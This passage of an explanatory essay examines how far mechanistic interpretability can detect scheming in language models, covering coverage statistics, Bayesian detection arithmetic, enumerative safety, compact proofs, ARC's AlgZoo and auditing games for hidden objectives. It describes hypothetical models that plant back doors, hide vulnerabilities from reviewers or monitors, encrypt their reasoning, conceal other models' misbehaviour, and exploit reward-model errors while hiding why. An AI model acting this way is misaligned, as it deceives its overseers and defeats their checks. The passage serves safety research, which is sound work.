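| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 per cent | 35.3 per cent | 15.0 per cent |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 per cent | 17.2 per cent | 9.6 per cent |
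| Drori, dense | 13.2 per cent | 9.0 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 per cent | 5.0 per cent | 0.4 per cent |

In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, the share of explained weights falls from 12 per cent to almost nothing when the explanations have to hold reliably on new samples of text. Most of the apparent coverage depended on the particular text the researchers used to test the weights. The new samples were the same kind of text, so the figures don't show whether the explanations would hold on a quite different kind.

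The share of parts explained also depends on which parts we count. About 99 per cent of the weights in the first model are zero, and a zero weight needs no explanation. The explained share is over 99 per cent if we include these weights and 15 per cent if we leave them out. Using a different language model to write the explanations also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

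These explanations describe when a weight matters, but not what it does when it matters. They also can't express anything that depends on the meaning of a passage, so the true share of explainable weights may be higher. Still, they can add detail that an explanation of a whole neuron leaves out. For example, the nine incoming weights of one neuron in the sparse code model respond to different cases, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, while the neuron as a whole seems simply to detect numbers.

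For dense models, a more promising approach may be to split the weights into better units before trying to explain them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method breaks each weight matrix into a sum of simpler pieces, of which only a few should be necessary for any one input, and uses adversarial ablations during training to check that the others are unnecessary. The pieces in attention layers typically span several heads, which suggests that individual heads, the units studied in the work on induction and copy suppression, are the wrong units to explain. The researchers also tested their understanding of the pieces by editing the weights by hand to change the model's algorithm.

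In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao writes that the strongest metrics researchers can devise "give a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques", so they have to measure progress with weaker ones. He sees this as room for improvement, and hopes that better metrics could eventually lead to a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. A commenter doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle, arguing that to be certain of any answer about a network, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in it overturns that answer. Showing this would require accounting for all the detail that the explanation was supposed to make unnecessary.

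## Showing that something is present and showing that it is absent

Undiscovered structure in a network could disprove some claims about it but not others. Suppose a language model writes software for a company, and researchers find that it adds a back door whenever a comment in the code names a certain bank. They can prove this by running the model on such a comment, and nothing they later discover in the rest of the network will change that result. To prove that the model never adds back doors, they would have to account for every part of the network and every comment that anyone could write.

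The uses of interpretability rest on claims of five kinds, which differ in the coverage they require.

| Claim | Coverage it requires | What the residual would have to contain for the claim to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous mechanism exists somewhere | The mechanism, and one input that sets it off | Something that always cancels the mechanism |
| This one act had this cause | The parts that influenced the act, on that input and close variants of it | Another cause that would explain the act |
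| This signal tracks this property | Very few parts, but high reliability on every kind of input where people will rely on the signal | Cases where the signal and the property come apart |
| This change will have this effect | The changed parts and whatever depends on them | Another route to the old behaviour, or a side effect |
| No dangerous mechanism exists anywhere | Every part, on every input | One dangerous mechanism |

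Researchers can show that a network contains something dangerous by finding one dangerous part, though they may have to go through much of the network to find it. To show that the network contains nothing dangerous, they have to check every part, and combinations of parts as well if parts that are harmless alone can be dangerous together.

An explanation of one act has to hold for only one input, on which most features are inactive. It still includes a small claim of absence, because investigators who conclude that a model acted out of confusion have to rule out other causes within the model.

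A signal can be useful even if nobody knows how the network produces it, provided that it keeps matching the property, but it is hard to know whether it will. In a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the researcher Sam Marks imagines a model with one feature for "this is true" and another for "humans believe this". If the two agree on every statement that people can label, a probe trained on those statements might be detecting either. Marks thinks that researchers could tell them apart with a rough understanding of the mechanism, for example by showing that one of them depends on features for social reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, a participant in the dialogue, replied that researchers might instead find some 30,000 features that all look a bit like truth, with no clear gap between the best candidates and the rest.

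### What an empty search is worth

Suppose researchers inspect a random share *c* of a model's parts, and that *k* of the parts would each reveal scheming to anyone who looked at them. Each revealing part escapes inspection with probability 1 − *c*. All of them escape with probability (1 − *c*)^*k*, so the chance of detection is

*d* = 1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*.

If the researchers find nothing, they should lower their odds that the model is scheming. Suppose their search detects scheming, when it is present, with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, they should then multiply the odds by 1 − *d*. To cut the odds by a factor of ten, they need *d* to be 90 per cent, which would lower a 10 per cent probability of scheming to about 1.1 per cent.

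| Revealing parts (*k*) | Chance of detection after inspecting 1 per cent | Probability of scheming after that search finds nothing, starting from 10 per cent | Share to inspect for a tenfold reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per cent | 9.9 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 10 | 9.6 per cent | 9.1 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 100 | 63 per cent | 3.9 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| 500 | 99.3 per cent | 0.07 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

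The required coverage therefore depends heavily on *k*, which nobody knows. Greenblatt said similarly in the dialogue that success would depend on how researchers sample the components and on what fraction of them reveal the scheming, and that this fraction depends on how researchers divide the network into components.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that the fraction might be large. If at least 1 per cent of a model's circuits were "in on" the scheming, he reasoned, a random sample of several hundred should normally reveal it. A sample of 300 would have at least a 95 per cent chance of including one of those circuits, and in a model with a billion circuits it would cover only 0.00003 per cent of the total. Dearnaley also thought that a model might learn to scheme by reusing the mechanism it uses to represent human liars in stories. Researchers could then activate the mechanism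 with a story about a liar, locate it, and trace what else it influences. A separate copy would be harder to find, because no obvious text would activate it.

A small *k* is just as easy to imagine. A scheming model could rely mostly on the parts that an honest model uses to plan and to understand people, and differ only in a few parts that determine when it uses them to deceive.

Researchers also can't use loss recovered in place of *c*. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a page of notes on interpretability, Bushnaq points out that if someone destroyed 95 per cent of GPT-4's circuits, the remaining 5 per cent might still get many of the most common predictions roughly right. An explanation could therefore fit well on average while omitting nearly all the parts where scheming might be found.

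### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes random sampling, but researchers usually examine the parts they can interpret. If the scheming takes place entirely in parts that nobody can interpret, *d* is zero however large *k* is. Clustering can also lower the chance of detection. If all 100 revealing parts are in one of a model's 100 layers, and the researchers inspect one whole layer chosen at random, they examine 1 per cent of the network and their chance of detection is 1 per cent instead of 63 per cent.

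A non-random search can also do better than the formula. Oliver Habryka, who moderated the dialogue, suggested asking a model an innocuous question related to escape and checking whether the neurons associated with murder and deception activated. He accepted that this would miss most forms of deception because coverage is so poor, but thought a positive result would clearly mean something.

It is more doubtful that researchers would recognise a revealing part on sight. If they recognise each one with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − *rc*)^*k*. With *r* at 10 per cent, inspecting 1 per cent of a model that has 100 revealing parts gives a 9.5 per cent chance of detection instead of 63 per cent. Nanda said in the dialogue that he expects deception to split into many smaller and subtler features, which blend into a model's general understanding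 of social situations. Someone who looked at one of these features might see nothing alarming.

It is worse if the failures go together. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* warns that an AI might simply encrypt its thoughts, in which case every revealing part would look like noise. Let *b* be the probability that the researchers' methods would miss this model's scheming wherever they looked. Then

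*d* = (1 − *b*) × (1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*),

which can never exceed 1 − *b*. If *b* is 20 per cent, even an inspection of the whole network can't reduce the odds of scheming by more than a factor of five. Beyond a certain point, more coverage does almost nothing and only better recognition helps.

False alarms mainly weaken positive results. Let *a* be the chance that an inspection raises an alarm on an innocent model, and *d* the chance that it raises one on a scheming model. An alarm multiplies the odds of scheming by *d*/*a*, and the absence of one multiplies them by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *a*). Suppose researchers inspect 10,000 parts of a model and one innocent part in a thousand looks suspicious. They will get about ten false alarms from any model, so *a* is nearly 1 and an alarm alone is almost no evidence of scheming. They have to check each suspicious part with a better test before it can count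 as evidence.

### Incrimination and exoneration

When researchers inspect little of a network, an alarm can change the odds of scheming much more than silence does. If only one part of the network would reveal scheming and they inspect 1 per cent of the network, silence reduces the odds by only 1 per cent. An alarm is unlikely at that coverage, but if false alarms occur in just one innocent model in 10,000, it raises the odds a hundredfold.

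In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023, Greenblatt argued for an asymmetry of this kind. He and Buck Shlegeris, both of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, were the more sceptical participants. Greenblatt thought that successful interpretability could find inputs that lead a model to try to take over, which would be strong evidence that the model was dangerous. Anyone can check such an input by running the model on it, without trusting the methods that found it. But he thought it unlikely that even successful research would ever lower his estimate of the odds that a model was scheming by more than a factor of ten.

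One of Greenblatt's reasons was that the unexplained parts could contain the scheming. But he thought the limit would probably remain even if researchers explained the whole network. Suppose they rewrote it as a huge program with understandable variables, in which every passage makes sense on its own. The passages might still interact in unforeseen ways and together amount to scheming. A program with a million parts has about 500 billion pairs of parts, not counting larger groups. He made an exception for a program with a very clean organisation, which would limit the possible interactions, but he considered this very unlikely.

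He also doubted that anyone could measure how well the methods recognise scheming, because models that researchers build to scheme may differ internally from models that learn to scheme in ordinary training. This doubt bears on *b* in the calculation above. To exceed Greenblatt's factor of ten, researchers would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that their methods would work on whatever form of scheming the model had.

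The factor of ten is Greenblatt's personal judgement, which nobody has tested by measurement. A tenfold reduction in the odds of scheming would be sizeable, taking the probability from 50 per cent to about 9. Whether that is enough depends on the initial probability and on how much harm the model could do. Shlegeris made a similar point about the plan to list all of a model's features. He thought there was probably no single threshold, and that the interesting quantity was how far the evidence favours safety as the explained share grows.

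This asymmetry favours narrow incrimination over universal exoneration, as Google DeepMind does. The team's example is a model that introduces a security vulnerability into critical monitoring code. If the model was scheming, its developers should raise the alarm and fix the problem thoroughly, and they will need rigorous evidence to persuade others that this is necessary. If it was confused, they should still reduce the risk but needn't panic. Telling scheming from confusion is easy when a model misbehaves constantly, but much harder when it misbehaves rarely and tries to avoid detection.

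An investigation like this can also clear the model, but only of that act, and this usually requires reading more of the network than incriminating it does. If investigators find that the model represented the vulnerability as a way to disable the monitor, and that removing this representation makes the vulnerability disappear, they have good evidence of a harmful purpose. If they find signs of confusion instead, the model may also have had a harmful purpose, represented in a part of the network they could not read.

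### Hidden structure and screening off

Greenblatt doubted only that anyone could confidently rule out scheming. The commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* who doubted that full understanding is possible went further, because their argument about hidden structure applies to every answer about a network. The commenter thought the problem would remain even with unlimited time to look up the details relevant to one question.

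This argument is persuasive for claims of absence, but it doesn't apply to every answer. The back door is an exception because running the model uses all of its parts, including those nobody has explained, so the result already reflects whatever they do. Another exception comes from how language models are built. A standard model calculates its next-word probabilities from the last layer's activations at the current position, using fixed weights. We can therefore be certain, without knowing what any neuron does, that if two texts produce the same activations there, the model makes the same prediction for both, whatever happened in earlier layers.

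Researchers can also account for a part without describing it, by putting a limit on how much it can affect the result. Suppose the parts they understand favour refusing a request by 10 units, and all the others together can shift the total by at most 3. The model will then refuse, whatever structure the other parts contain. In a large network, such limits will often be too loose to help. A thousand unexplained parts that can each contribute 0.1 units could shift the total by 100 if they all pushed in the same direction. Their effects may almost always cancel out, but researchers would have to study the parts in detail to be certain that they always do.

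John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed a less demanding goal in a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. Researchers should look for a small set of variables that screens off one part of a system from the rest. If *Y* is an outcome, *V* the small set and *X* everything else that might matter, then *V* screens off *Y* from *X* when

*P*(*Y* | *V*, *X*) = *P*(*Y* | *V*).

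Once we know *V*, learning *X* doesn't change our prediction of *Y*. Wentworth regards such findings as a unit of progress between not knowing how a network works and fully understanding it. They are useful before we reach full understanding because they rule out many interactions at once. But they need high precision, perhaps several nines when the outcome carries a lot of information.

In the same comments, Bushnaq gave the example of an imaginary model that is asked to draw a giraffe. The first thirty layers process the request and reduce it to fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and the next thirty layers draw the animal from these numbers alone. Researchers who want to know what the model will draw can therefore read the numbers and ignore the language processing.

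Bushnaq's own aim was to criticise sparse autoencoders. He expected that an autoencoder trained on the later layers would find features for giraffes and the other animals in the data, although those layers calculate only with the fifty numbers. If someone set the numbers to suit a unicorn, the model would draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none. A list of the animals that the autoencoder found would therefore be a poor guide to what the model can draw. This is a serious problem for a claim of absence, because the dangerous behaviour might be a new combination of familiar variables.

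Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that a language model differs from the animal model because it performs a huge number of tasks, but only about one at a time. A single short list of variables could not describe them all. If so, researchers might find a different screening set for each task but never one for the whole model. A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* similarly suggested that every small region of the data might have its own valid explanation even if no global one exists. Local explanations would be enough to support a claim about one act or one task. To support a claim about all inputs, researchers would also have to show that the explained regions together cover every input.

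Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, objected to Wentworth that circuit research already looks for small sets of parts that determine a behaviour. But to recover 99 per cent of the loss, even for one behaviour, researchers have to include a large fraction of the model. Wentworth suggested repeatedly studying what remained unexplained until the explanation was good enough. Shah answered that researchers had tried this and it wasn't enough. He guessed that the networks themselves are messy at that level of precision, whereas Wentworth blamed primitive methods. OpenAI has since published sparse circuits that give Wentworth some support, but they come from small models trained to be easier to understand.

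Those circuits also show how hard it is to test for screening off. The OpenAI team froze everything outside a circuit at its average activity, so its results show only that the circuit is sufficient when the other parts have those values. To establish screening off, researchers have to hold the circuit's activity fixed, vary the rest, and find that the outcome stays the same. Causal scrubbing comes closer to this because it varies the supposedly irrelevant parts.

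Any such test covers only the inputs tried. If 3,000 random inputs produce no exception, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that exceptions occur on fewer than about one input in a thousand. That would be good evidence about how the model usually decides whether to refuse a request. But a mechanism that bypasses the screening variables on one input in a million would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of showing up in those tests.

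## Enumerative safety and proving a model safe

Enumerative safety is the plan to rule out dangerous mechanisms, even ones that rarely act, by listing every feature in a model and checking that none takes part in anything harmful. No other use of interpretability requires as much coverage, because any feature missing from the list could be dangerous.

The plan appears in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic about how small networks store more features than they have dimensions. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, restated it as a long-term goal. He wants to be able to make claims like "a model will never lie", which roughly have the form

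for every input *x*, the model does not deliberately do *B* on *x*.

Machine learning normally deals with averages over typical inputs, and nobody can check every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 words. But the model processes all of them with the same features, of which there may be only a few billion. Olah suggests that a complete set of features might give researchers "a hook to enumerate over", but he calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and says it is very unclear how to capture what makes a failure deliberate.

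Searching the list of features for "deception" wouldn't be enough to tell whether a model is safe, because a model has to represent lies in order to follow a novel. *Toy Models of Superposition* accepts that any model of the world will represent unsavoury behaviour. A safety claim would have to be subtler, for example that no feature for deception takes part in the circuits that determine what the model tells its users. Researchers would therefore need to know how the features connect as well as what they represent.

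### Why superposition prevents a complete list

If every neuron represented one feature, a list of neurons would be a list of features. Even if the features didn't line up with neurons, researchers could find one feature's direction, remove it from the activations, and repeat until nothing remained.

Superposition makes this impossible. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, as arrows 120 degrees apart. If we remove the first feature's direction, the other two end up on a single line, pointing in opposite directions. They now look like one feature that can be positive or negative.

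The features also interfere with each other. If only the first is active, with strength 1, a reading of the second gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into the correct value of 0. But if the second and third are both active with strength 1, the reading of the second is 0.5 instead of 1.

Researchers could train models without superposition, but *Toy Models of Superposition* predicts that this would reduce performance considerably. They can instead use sparse autoencoders to try to recover the features after training. This is a weak way to enumerate features, because researchers choose the length of the list in advance. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) decomposed the same 512 neurons using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Larger dictionaries tend to split a feature into several narrower ones, so there is no obvious point at which the list is complete.

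### The 99 per cent argument

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt argued from three premises that ambitious uses of this kind would require researchers to explain about 99 per cent of a large model's performance.

1. What makes a strong model dangerous is among the things that separate it from weaker, harmless models.
2. Those things account for only a small share of the model's total improvement over a crude baseline.
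3. An explanation that falls short by more than this share might leave out all of them.

An explanation that recovers 90 per cent of the performance might therefore cover only what a harmless model also does. Greenblatt based his threshold on an unchecked comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, which he called napkin math.

The first premise is plausible for scheming, which takes planning and an understanding of one's own situation. It is less plausible for harms that weak models can already cause, such as flattering users or repeating dangerous instructions. Converting loss into training compute gives good support for the second premise, although the exact percentage depends on the baseline. The third premise is only that the explanation *might* miss the danger. This means researchers can't conclude from a 90 per cent explanation that the danger is absent, but they could still be lucky and find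 something dangerous in it.

By the argument's own logic, though, the threshold should be much higher than 99 per cent. Suppose a model misbehaves on one word in a million, and an explanation that omits the misbehaviour adds 10 to the loss on that word. The average loss rises by 0.00001. If the model's improvement over the baseline is 5, the explanation still recovers 99.9998 per cent of it. A high percentage of average loss recovered therefore can't show that a rare behaviour is absent or that the explanation is safe to rely on, although a low percentage does show that the explanation is inadequate.

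Nanda was unconvinced that interpretability in general needs anything like 99 per cent. He expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in strange ways, which would make such a figure very hard to reach. But he was pessimistic about enumerative safety, and guessed that it would need something like 99.9 per cent.

An explanation this complete would also be very long. One rough estimate assumes that human concepts can make it at most a thousand times shorter than the model itself. For a model with a trillion parameters, counted at only one bit each, the explanation would take at least a billion bits. At 10 bits per word and 500 words per page, that is at least 200,000 pages.

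A person reading 250 words a minute would need just over three working years to finish it, so a large team could read it in a month. The team would find it much harder to notice that passages on pages 900 and 150,000 were dangerous together.

### Can a smaller explanation be enough?

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* discusses several ways to avoid explaining nearly everything. One is to explain only the parts that matter for safety, but to explain more than 98 per cent of what those parts do. In it, Greenblatt doubts that anyone could explain them so precisely without understanding the parts they interact with. For example, to know exactly what a feature for "this person is being misled" does, researchers would have to know what activates it and what later layers do with it. They would also have to know that the parts they had set aside were irrelevant to safety, which is another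 claim of absence.

Researchers could also concentrate on tasks where a strong model does much better than a weak one. Greenblatt's example is a set of programming problems. GPT-4 solves 50 per cent of them and GPT-3.5 solves 20 per cent, so an explanation that solved 40 per cent would have to contain something GPT-3.5 lacks. But he thought reaching 40 per cent would be about as hard as reaching 98 per cent on ordinary text, because writing a program involves so much of the model. The programming problems also don't test for deception, so the explanation might omit everything that matters for it.

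A third hope is to rule out a behaviour without understanding most of the model. People can already do this to some extent by reading a model's written reasoning and seeing that certain plans aren't there. Perhaps they could inspect a model's active features in the same way. Greenblatt replied that there is no particular reason to expect the part of the model's activations that the features don't explain to be free of interesting computation. Sparse autoencoders' structured errors support his view.

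He wanted researchers to test this hope by building some models that use a certain algorithm and others that don't, then checking whether they can use interpretability to tell them apart. Such tests are hard to make fair. If the builders are limited to simple training methods, they may produce something much easier to detect than natural scheming. But if they are allowed any method, they can optimise the model against the detection tools and defeat tools that would have caught a natural schemer.

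Percentages might also improve by themselves as models grow, since the same percentage of loss corresponds to a larger share of the training compute for a weaker model. Greenblatt was sceptical that larger models would be easier to explain, but he said he would be impressed if researchers could explain arbitrary parts of GPT-2 Medium so well that, with every part replaced by its explanation, the model performed as well as GPT-2 Small.

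The most convincing reply is that safety isn't all or nothing, as Shlegeris suggested, and that evidence for it grows, though unevenly, as researchers explain more of the network. In the simplest case, where only one part would reveal the danger, explaining half the parts without finding it halves the odds of danger. Explaining 90 per cent reduces the odds by a factor of 10, 99 per cent by 100 and 99.9 per cent by 1,000. The last tenth of the work therefore reduces the odds far more than the first nine tenths, provided that researchers would recognise the danger when they saw it.

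### Harmless parts and dangerous wholes

Dangerous behavior is hard to recognize even with a complete list of a model's features, because features can be harmless alone and dangerous together. Suppose a coding model has one feature for the weak points of a program and another for what a reviewer is likely to notice. Neither would look suspicious on the list, since an honest model needs the first to write secure code and the second to explain it clearly. But a model could also use them together to put a vulnerability where the reviewer won't look.

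Olah describes a similar effect in image classifiers. The layer just before a network's dog-head detector has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on this earlier layer will find a "dog detector", although no single feature there stands for dogs. A list of the layer's features would not include dogs, even though the features together could already determine whether the network detects one.

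Combinations are hard to find because a neuron's response to several features isn't the sum of its responses to each. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), where *a* and *b* are features that are either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when both features are 1, and 0 otherwise. Someone who tested the features separately would conclude that neither affects the neuron.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) measures how common this is in a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is a version of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with a single list of features. On average, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for only 30 per cent of the total strength of the features acting on it. When the researchers kept only that feature at each neuron in the middle layer, they retained 10 per cent of the performance that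 the crosscoder's full reconstruction recovered. Describing the features one at a time would therefore have missed most of what that layer does.

The researchers reduced the problem by penalising interactions when they trained the crosscoder. With a moderate penalty, the strongest features alone retained 63 per cent of the performance. A stronger penalty raised their share of the total strength to 80 per cent, but it also raised the reconstruction error by 20 per cent. Their initial findings also suggest that interactions are significant in sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appears. If this holds more widely, a list of separate features would be least informative about the behaviour that enumeration is meant to rule out.

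Superposition makes it harder to tell which features really interact. Because features share neurons, two unrelated features can appear to be connected. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these spurious connections interference weights. Researchers can ignore most of them when studying a single input, because most features are inactive. To describe a model's behaviour on all inputs, they have to separate the real connections from the spurious ones. Olah and colleagues consider this a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining whole models.

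The features may also be the wrong units, as in Bushnaq's example of the model that draws animals. Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries raise the same doubt because they vary so much in size. If a dictionary of 512 features and one of 131,072 both describe the same neurons, at most one can match the units the network computes with, and perhaps neither does.

### AI systems as explainers

People probably couldn't trace the combinations of a billion features, but AI systems might. Olah thinks there is a significant chance that automated interpretability will be very important, because AI is improving so quickly that interpretability may need automation to keep up. He also hopes that features come in families, as curve detectors for different orientations do. An explainer could then describe each family once instead of every member separately.

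Olah would still prefer a method that people can carry out themselves. He compares automated interpretability to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which no person can understand. He worries more about whether we could trust the model that does the explaining. There may be ways around this, but he expects many of them to make interpretability fail in the same circumstances as other safety methods. For example, if an AI company already relies on one model to monitor another, a model that conceals other models' misbehaviour would undermine both the monitoring and the explanation.

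He suggests a compromise in which AI systems do most of the work and people verify the important parts. Random checks would be enough to catch a careless explainer. If 1 per cent of its descriptions were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten errors. But random checks would be unlikely to catch a dishonest explainer. If it misdescribed a single feature out of a billion, a sample of the same size would have a one in a million chance of including that feature.

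Even an honest explainer may not be reliable yet, since Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's pass rates depended heavily on which language model wrote the explanations.

### Compact proofs

With a mathematical proof, we would not need to trust the explainer, because a simple program can check a proof whoever wrote it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to turn an explanation into a proof. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it, a verifier program takes the model's weights and the explanation and returns a level of accuracy the model is certain to reach. A good explanation yields a strong guarantee from a short calculation. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is still true but usually weak.

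Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights. The models receive four numbers between 0 and 63 and must return the largest. In each model, a single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller integer, and copies whatever it attends to. The models are right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs can prove this, but the researchers used their explanation to avoid most of that work. For instance, they showed that they only needed to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

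| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92 per cent |
| Use the division into circuits, and check each by brute force | 34 million | 95.3 per cent |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2 per cent |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is shorter still but loses nearly thirty, because the explanation doesn't quite match the actual weights. The researchers treat the difference as noise, and a proof has to assume that this noise always does the most damage it could.

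The noise would hardly have mattered in an ordinary ablation test. When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on a number's position, accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent. The numbers in the direct path around the attention head are also too small to make much difference. Yet one short proof that simplified this path guaranteed 63 per cent accuracy, while a version that bounded errors more crudely guaranteed only 0.0003 per cent for the same models.

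These worst-case errors also multiply from layer to layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* gives the rule for a proof based on a crosscoder. If *ε*ₗ is the largest possible error after layer *l*, then

*ε*ₗ ≤ *K*ₗ *ε*ₗ₋₁ + *δ*ₗ,

where *K*ₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference and *δ*ₗ is the new error it adds. Suppose every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01. The bound is then about 10 after ten layers and more than 10,000 after twenty, even if the actual errors nearly cancel. In the story-writing model, the researchers obtained informative bounds for single layers but none for the whole model.

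Proofs can nevertheless expose explanations that only seem right. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports on 100 networks with one hidden layer, trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. One candidate explanation gave no useful guarantee for any network. A better one guaranteed nearly 100 per cent accuracy for about half of them and 0 per cent for the rest. The researchers examined the failures and found that many of those networks did deviate from the explanation. The 100 networks differed only in their random starting weights, so even a correct explanation of one may not apply to another.

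More recent work on larger transformers aims for narrower guarantees. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify statements about attention for the infinitely many inputs close to a given one, for example that the same few words continue to receive the most attention. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver, a program that either proves a logical statement or finds a counterexample, to check whether a small circuit makes the same decisions as a readable program throughout a stated range of inputs. The researchers state that they do not aim to verify arbitrary language models. They built circuits that they could verify after attempts to find checkable ones in trained models failed.

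Proving that a model is highly accurate would do little to show that it is safe. The proof of 95.3 per cent accuracy allows the model to be wrong on nearly 800,000 of its 16.8 million inputs, and a scheming model could do harm by misbehaving on far fewer. The method works for any property that researchers can define formally, so in principle they could bound how often a model acts harmfully instead of how often it errs. Returning the largest number is easy to define, but nobody has a formal definition of deceiving users.

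### AlgZoo

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a set of even smaller networks, as a challenge. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but has not succeeded.

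ARC has an unusually exact definition of understanding. An explanation must yield an estimate of the model's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running the model on examples. ARC then counts how much surprise remains, in bits, where one bit is the surprise of learning the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The count includes every check in the explanation that could have come out differently. ARC considers the understanding full if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model.

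The definition works well for a model with 10 parameters that compares two numbers. ARC divided the possible inputs into a few regions, in each of which the model applies a simple linear formula, and deduced that it should fail about once in 13,000 tries, which is very close to the measured rate. ARC needed 14 bits to check the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 to compare coefficients in some of the regions, and 22 to confirm that two pairs of coefficients are almost equal. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much optimisation as training had to do.

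This approach fails for deeper models, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The 432-parameter model has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and finds the second-largest with 95.3 per cent accuracy. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and others compare the latest number with similar maximums. ARC extended this idea to build a model by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, but it has 22 neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained model's neurons to them. Most of the trained model's other eleven neurons have too many connections to treat separately, and small errors in the approximations add up.

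Testing the model on 10,000 random sequences takes a fraction of a second and measures its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would still consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the accuracy equally well from the weights with the same amount of computation. Readers who took up the challenge have since described more of the neurons, but much of what they reported came from observing the model as it ran, and ARC asks for a deduction from the weights.

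The difficulty of proving things about a model depends on its structure and the standard of proof, as well as its size. Gross and colleagues' models are almost twenty times larger than the AlgZoo model, but most of their behaviour follows from one clean mechanism, and the proofs only had to come within a few points of the true accuracy. The AlgZoo model relies on many overlapping mechanisms, and ARC sets a stricter standard. Language models can easily find the second-largest number in a sequence, so ARC regards fully understanding the AlgZoo models that do this as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. A partial explanation may still be enough for uses that rely on weaker claims.

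ARC plans to find algorithms that produce such estimates automatically. According to *Returning to ARC*, a later post by its executive director, the organisation is likely to grow rapidly and intends to use mechanistic explanations to detect and address misalignment. One intended application is estimating the probability of behaviour so rare that random testing would almost always miss it.

ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability, because an algorithm could produce the estimate without giving an explanation that people understand. If the approach worked on large models, it could provide some of the assurance Olah hoped to get from a complete list of features, without anyone having to write the list.

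## Auditing a trained model for hidden objectives

Developers use "audit" to mean either certifying that a model is safe or searching it for hidden flaws. Certification requires understanding as much of the network as enumeration does, but a search can succeed when auditors understand very little of it.

In practice companies search their models for hidden objectives, but a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, lists this as one of two major difficulties with audits, along with the amount of human work they take. Anthropic addresses it with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a known flaw and people who don't know what it is try to find it. Their success rate is an estimate of the chance of detection, but it applies to a real model only if that model's flaws are about as easy to find as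 the implanted one.

### The model with a hidden objective

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. They built a model that does whatever it predicts reward models will score highly. A reward model is a network that scores another model's answers during training, in place of human judges.

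*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired the objective. The model was first trained on text that included fictional documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, like a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, like an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

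The model therefore has dozens of odd habits with a single cause. An auditor who notices chocolate in every recipe has found one habit but not the cause. To win the game, auditors have to discover that the model has learned that its habits exploit errors in reward models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams audited a model without knowing its hidden objective, and three of them found it. The teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, which helped them identify the objective by showing which features were active in the model. Other techniques used only the model's text. In one, auditors get the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because it may reveal things there that it learned to hide when answering as the assistant.

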